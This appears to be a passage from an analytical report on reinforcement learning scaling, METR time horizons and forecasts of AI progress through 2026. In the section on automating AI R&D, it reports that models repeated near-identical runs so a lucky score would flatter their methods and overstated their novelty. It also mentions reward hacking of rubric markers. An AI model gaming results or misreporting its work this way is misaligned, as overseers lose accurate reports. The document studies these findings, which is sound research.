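These indices show gains across many benchmarks. But most benchmarks have answers that someone can mark, so they are weaker evidence about work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Kinniment and colleagues looked at such work more directly and found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. This is the best evidence that training on checkable tasks transfers to other work, but companies also train their models on human preferences and other data, which may explain the improvement instead.

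Ord predicts that reinforcement learning will teach narrow skills, based on history as well as his count of bits. In DeepMind's early work on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder for a program to learn another, and its board-game programs could be superhuman at Go but unable to play noughts and crosses. By contrast, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which got most of their ability from pre-training, surprised even their developers with skills nobody had trained them for. The Atari comparison is imperfect because those programs started from scratch, while a language model already has broad knowledge it can draw on when practising a task.

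People who work on training report something in between. Chetan Rane, who heads Scale AI's work on agents and environments, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". He sees models diverging as some companies concentrate on coding and others on business or consumer tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths problems are easy to produce but transfer less well to other abilities, and another person thought that demand for them might be shrinking. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, too, maths training brought little improvement in programming and science. Companies are now paying for separate environments in which models file expense reports or update customer records, which suggests that training on code isn't enough. Scale AI and the startups profit from this demand, but their customers have no reason to buy environments they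 don't need.

Even in software engineering, some qualities are hard to check automatically. Many programs can pass the same unit tests, and a researcher in the interviews noted that some are much better designed than others. A model trained only on the tests gets the same reward for a tidy program as for one that the next programmer will struggle to change. For this kind of reason, Greenblatt expects models' abilities on easily checked tasks to exceed their usefulness in real work.

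Developers can try to extend this training to tasks such as essays and business plans by having a language model mark answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. They then rely less on skills transferring from other tasks, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the marker's errors (reward hacking). DeepSeek's 400 steps suggest how soon that can become a problem. Better markers would allow longer training. Greenblatt thinks advances in verification could help with qualities such as clean code, but in 2025 he doubted that methods for checking proofs in ordinary language would help much outside maths.

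Weak transfer makes broad progress more expensive, because each field needs its own tasks and verifiers. In fields where nobody can build a good enough verifier, it could leave models much weaker than they are in maths and code. Companies also use environments without reinforcement learning, to collect successful solutions for a model to imitate. This requires only one good solution to a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that don't all get the same score from the verifier. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has invested in the environment company Prime Intellect, is optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning in particular.

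## Do these trends support forecasts of fast progress?

Forecasts of fast AI progress usually rest on four premises: extra compute brings predictable gains, compute keeps growing, training methods keep improving, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. People who forecast a slowdown reject at least one of these premises.

### The case for each side

Returns have been fairly regular, both within single training runs and across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for models without step-by-step reasoning and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But extending the first line would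 not have predicted the second, and several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't determine a growth rate. Returns can also diminish in a regular way, as they do on the upper half of a sigmoid.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and budgets are still rising. But people who expect a slowdown argue that compute for reinforcement learning could grow faster than total training compute only while it was a small share of the total.

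*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a sixth each year. AI systems now do part of the research, which could raise this rate of improvement. The rate could also fall if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or if finding new ones takes ever larger experiments.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Models are improving at work that is hard to score, but companies still buy separate environments for separate kinds of work.

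Fast progress doesn't require all four premises to hold. Compute and better methods can substitute for each other, so progress slows only if their combined growth falls. Weak transfer would mainly limit which kinds of work improve, but progress in maths and programming could stay fast.

### Forecasts from 2025 and what followed

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies were "very early on the scaling curve" for reinforcement learning. As Epoch AI quotes him, spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Large gains did follow. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. But Amodei gave no number or date for the gains, so almost any year of strong progress would have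 fit his forecast.

His remark about spending is harder to check. At the price DeepSeek paid for pre-training, hundreds of millions of dollars buys about 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in all of their training. But reinforcement learning can cost far more per operation, because chips are idle much of the time. If they performed a tenth as many operations per hour as in pre-training, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $200 million.

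In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that reinforcement learning compute would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow down. Going by xAI's launch chart, the first part came true within months, with Grok 4. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how they divide their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether or when they reached the same point.

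The slowdown has not appeared in METR's measurements. Josh You had allowed that reasoning models might keep improving quickly if better data and algorithms, rather than compute, had caused most of their progress.

In October 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reinforcement learning compute before the period of cheap scaling ended. This forecast is about cost rather than the pace of progress, and it follows from simple arithmetic once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training. Progress has not slowed so far in 2026, because companies had other ways to improve their models.

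Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, gave figures that are easier to check. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By March she considered this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction. The comparison is loose because METR had switched to harder tasks by then. Still, the March measurement was a poor reason for a large revision, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

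### How fast time horizons are growing

To estimate a time horizon, METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the model's time horizon, which is the value of t at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that H measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long the model works on it. These people are new to the task, so a new hire or freelancer could finish a two-hour task in two hours, while someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

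Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in November 2026. Earlier figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which replaced METR's original 170 tasks with a set of 228.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
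| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | 110 days | 10-fold |

Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the two estimates used mostly the same models. The difference between 89 and 110 days is therefore weak evidence that progress slowed during 2026. The rise from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but those two figures were also measured on different tasks.

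The measurement is least certain for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others take. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, which is why it needed the harder tasks it used in November.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, so a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from one end of this range to the other. On METR's January tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes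 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, so some of the fast growth between them may reflect the tasks rather than the models. This doesn't explain the growth since early 2025, because time horizons were already above 30 minutes by then.

METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would enormously change the estimated plateau. Researchers have the same difficulty estimating a ceiling early in a reinforcement learning run. So the good fit of an exponential so far doesn't rule out a plateau later.

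### Why exponential growth is compatible with diminishing returns

Time horizons can grow exponentially even if each unit of compute adds less than the one before, because compute grows exponentially. Suppose the time horizon rises only as the square root of compute, so that a tenfold longer horizon takes 100 times as much compute. If compute grows 100-fold a year, the horizon still grows tenfold a year, but it stops growing when compute does.

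Small gains in reliability also produce large gains in the time horizon. If each step has the same small chance ε of a mistake that ruins the result, the chance of completing an n-step task is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 50% at about 0.69/ε steps. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the model can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
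|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

On a benchmark of 100-step tasks, the first improvement adds 54 points and the second adds only 9, but each increases the time horizon tenfold. A log-linear or sigmoid trend on a fixed benchmark can therefore flatten while the time horizon keeps doubling.

Real tasks are more complicated because agents can notice and correct their mistakes, and some tasks are hard for reasons other than length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length and chance determined success, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

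### From compute growth to time horizons

A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year, or about tenfold growth. Compute growing fourfold and efficiency improving sixfold multiply to a 24-fold yearly increase in effective compute, meaning the compute that a developer would have needed with the previous year's methods. If the time horizon H grows as a power β of effective compute, then

24^β = 10, so β ≈ 0.72

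The horizon then grows more slowly than effective compute, and each doubling of the horizon takes 2.6 times as much. If compute alone had improved, β would have to be 1.66, meaning that quadrupling compute would make the horizon ten times as long. More plausibly, better methods produced much of the growth.

The same equation gives a rough idea of what would happen if one of the inputs slowed down:

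| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| None | 6-fold | 3.6-fold | 6.4 months |
| 4-fold | None | 2.7-fold | 8.3 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The three growth rates come from different periods and groups of models, and the equation assumes that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. The last two rows are also artificial because researchers need compute to find better methods. A company that stopped buying chips would probably see its efficiency gains slow too.

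The exponent of 0.72 can't serve as a scaling law for reinforcement learning because it covers pre-training and reinforcement learning together. It also leaves out test-time compute, which affects agents' scores.

### Where the recent gains came from

Kaplan credits most of the recent gains to algorithmic progress. He has better information about Anthropic's models than any outsider, and the low training compute of the 2026 Claude models supports his view. If a company's training runs stayed the same size, its efficiency would have to improve 24-fold a year to produce tenfold growth in the time horizon at the exponent above. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developing better algorithms takes many experiments.

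"Algorithmic progress" could include better network designs, cleaner text for pre-training, and better reinforcement learning. Comparing models with nearly the same pre-training loss, as Lorica did with GPT-4o and o3, shows the effect of reinforcement learning more closely. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures from Kaplan's charts. The capability scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measured loss on its own text, so the losses can't be compared between companies.

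| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than o1 at predicting text but scored lower on the index, so the gains from GPT-4o to o3 must have come mostly from what OpenAI did after pre-training. These gains are the best public evidence that reinforcement learning has a large effect, but they include the effect of longer answers, since o1 and o3 reason before they reply and GPT-4o does not. Better training problems and methods may have contributed too.

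A rough calculation suggests that growth in reinforcement learning compute alone explains less than half of OpenAI's gain since o3. OpenAI increased this compute about tenfold from o1 to o3, and the index rose by 6.5 points. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 19 months after o3, scored 176.4, which is 27 points higher than o3. If reinforcement learning compute grew fourfold a year over that period, the resulting ninefold increase would have added about 6 points at the earlier rate. A 100-fold increase would have added 13. The rest of the gain would have come from something else or from reinforcement learning that had become more productive. However, OpenAI hasn't published the real increase, and one pair of models is a weak basis for the rate.

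Pre-training may explain some of the recent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase. Since about February 2026, the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as between 2022 and early 2026. Anthropic's loss also fell quickly in 2026, from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, the capability index did not speed up as much as OpenAI's loss, so a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in the index. But reinforcement learning clearly can't account for all the progress in 2026.

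The timing of the earlier acceleration doesn't show what caused it either. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, while METR's time horizons began to grow faster that October. Epoch AI's later report notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more test-time compute all arrived within a few months of each other. To separate their effects, a developer would have to train the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and test every version with the same token budgets. No leading company has published such an experiment for its best models.

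### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

The fastest forecasts assume a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces still better AI. Researchers call a fully automated loop recursive self-improvement. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, companies already use agents to write code and run experiments, but people still set the priorities and judge the results.

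METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI R&D had sped up at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning behind these estimates.

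Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort even when compute for experiments is limited, and that effort must produce better models. A doubling of the pace of progress rules out the view that scarce compute makes extra labour almost useless, but Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. He also notes that some of the recent speed-up happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than because research effort increased.

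Inventing a new training method is a harder test than speeding up people's research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a method for training models after pre-training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

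GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time it took, and the model seems to have copied it from older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky score could make their methods look better, and their reports overstated how new the methods were. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the human method from their training data but still did not match its result. The models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

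This result comes from a single task with one human method as the target. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better on it than models would have a year earlier. The result is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. But it weakens forecasts that need AI to replace those people soon.

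### Time horizons and everyday work

METR's time horizons come mainly from self-contained programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that software can score. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration also lean towards maths and programming. The fourth measure, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, did not accelerate, though there were too few early scores to be sure. WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on.

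METR's November tests added work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can be improving at such work, as Kinniment and colleagues found, and still not do it well enough to be useful.

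Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even technical work inside AI companies is much harder for models than METR's tasks. He used capability scores to estimate the task length at which models should succeed 80% of the time, then compared this with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By his numbers, OpenAI's models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

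Using an 80% success threshold makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their time horizon on this work at 50% success was therefore probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible or badly described, an objection Naam himself discusses. If more than a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% on a representative set.

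A tenfold gap is large, but it affects the level of time horizons more than their rate of growth. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, one that is ten times shorter is a year behind. Naam believes the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. Four to seven months of data from a changing mix of tasks aren't enough to show which rate will last.

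### Which forecasts the curves can support

Reinforcement learning curves are useful for short-range forecasts when everything else is held fixed. A developer can use them to predict the rest of a run once its curve has started to flatten, to choose between two methods that have both run long enough, and to decide whether doubling compute again is worth the price. A developer can also use them, with less confidence, to plan a run ten times larger if small experiments have shown how to adjust the settings.

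Forecasting progress for a given calendar year also requires estimates of how fast compute will grow, how fast methods will improve and how scores translate into useful work. The fitted curve provides none of these, nor does it predict the effect of a new base model, which can put the next run on a different curve. So neither a 65% ceiling in one experiment nor a straight line in a company's launch chart is evidence of whether AI progress will continue.

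Small differences in the assumed growth rate soon produce large differences in the forecast. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach 270 hours by November 2027, about seven weeks of full-time work, and 2,700 hours a year later, more than a year of full-time work. At the slower average rate since 2019, it would reach about 97 and 350 hours on the same dates. That would be a slowdown compared with 2026, but models would still go from tasks of a few days to tasks of about two months. The published reinforcement learning curves are compatible with both growth rates.
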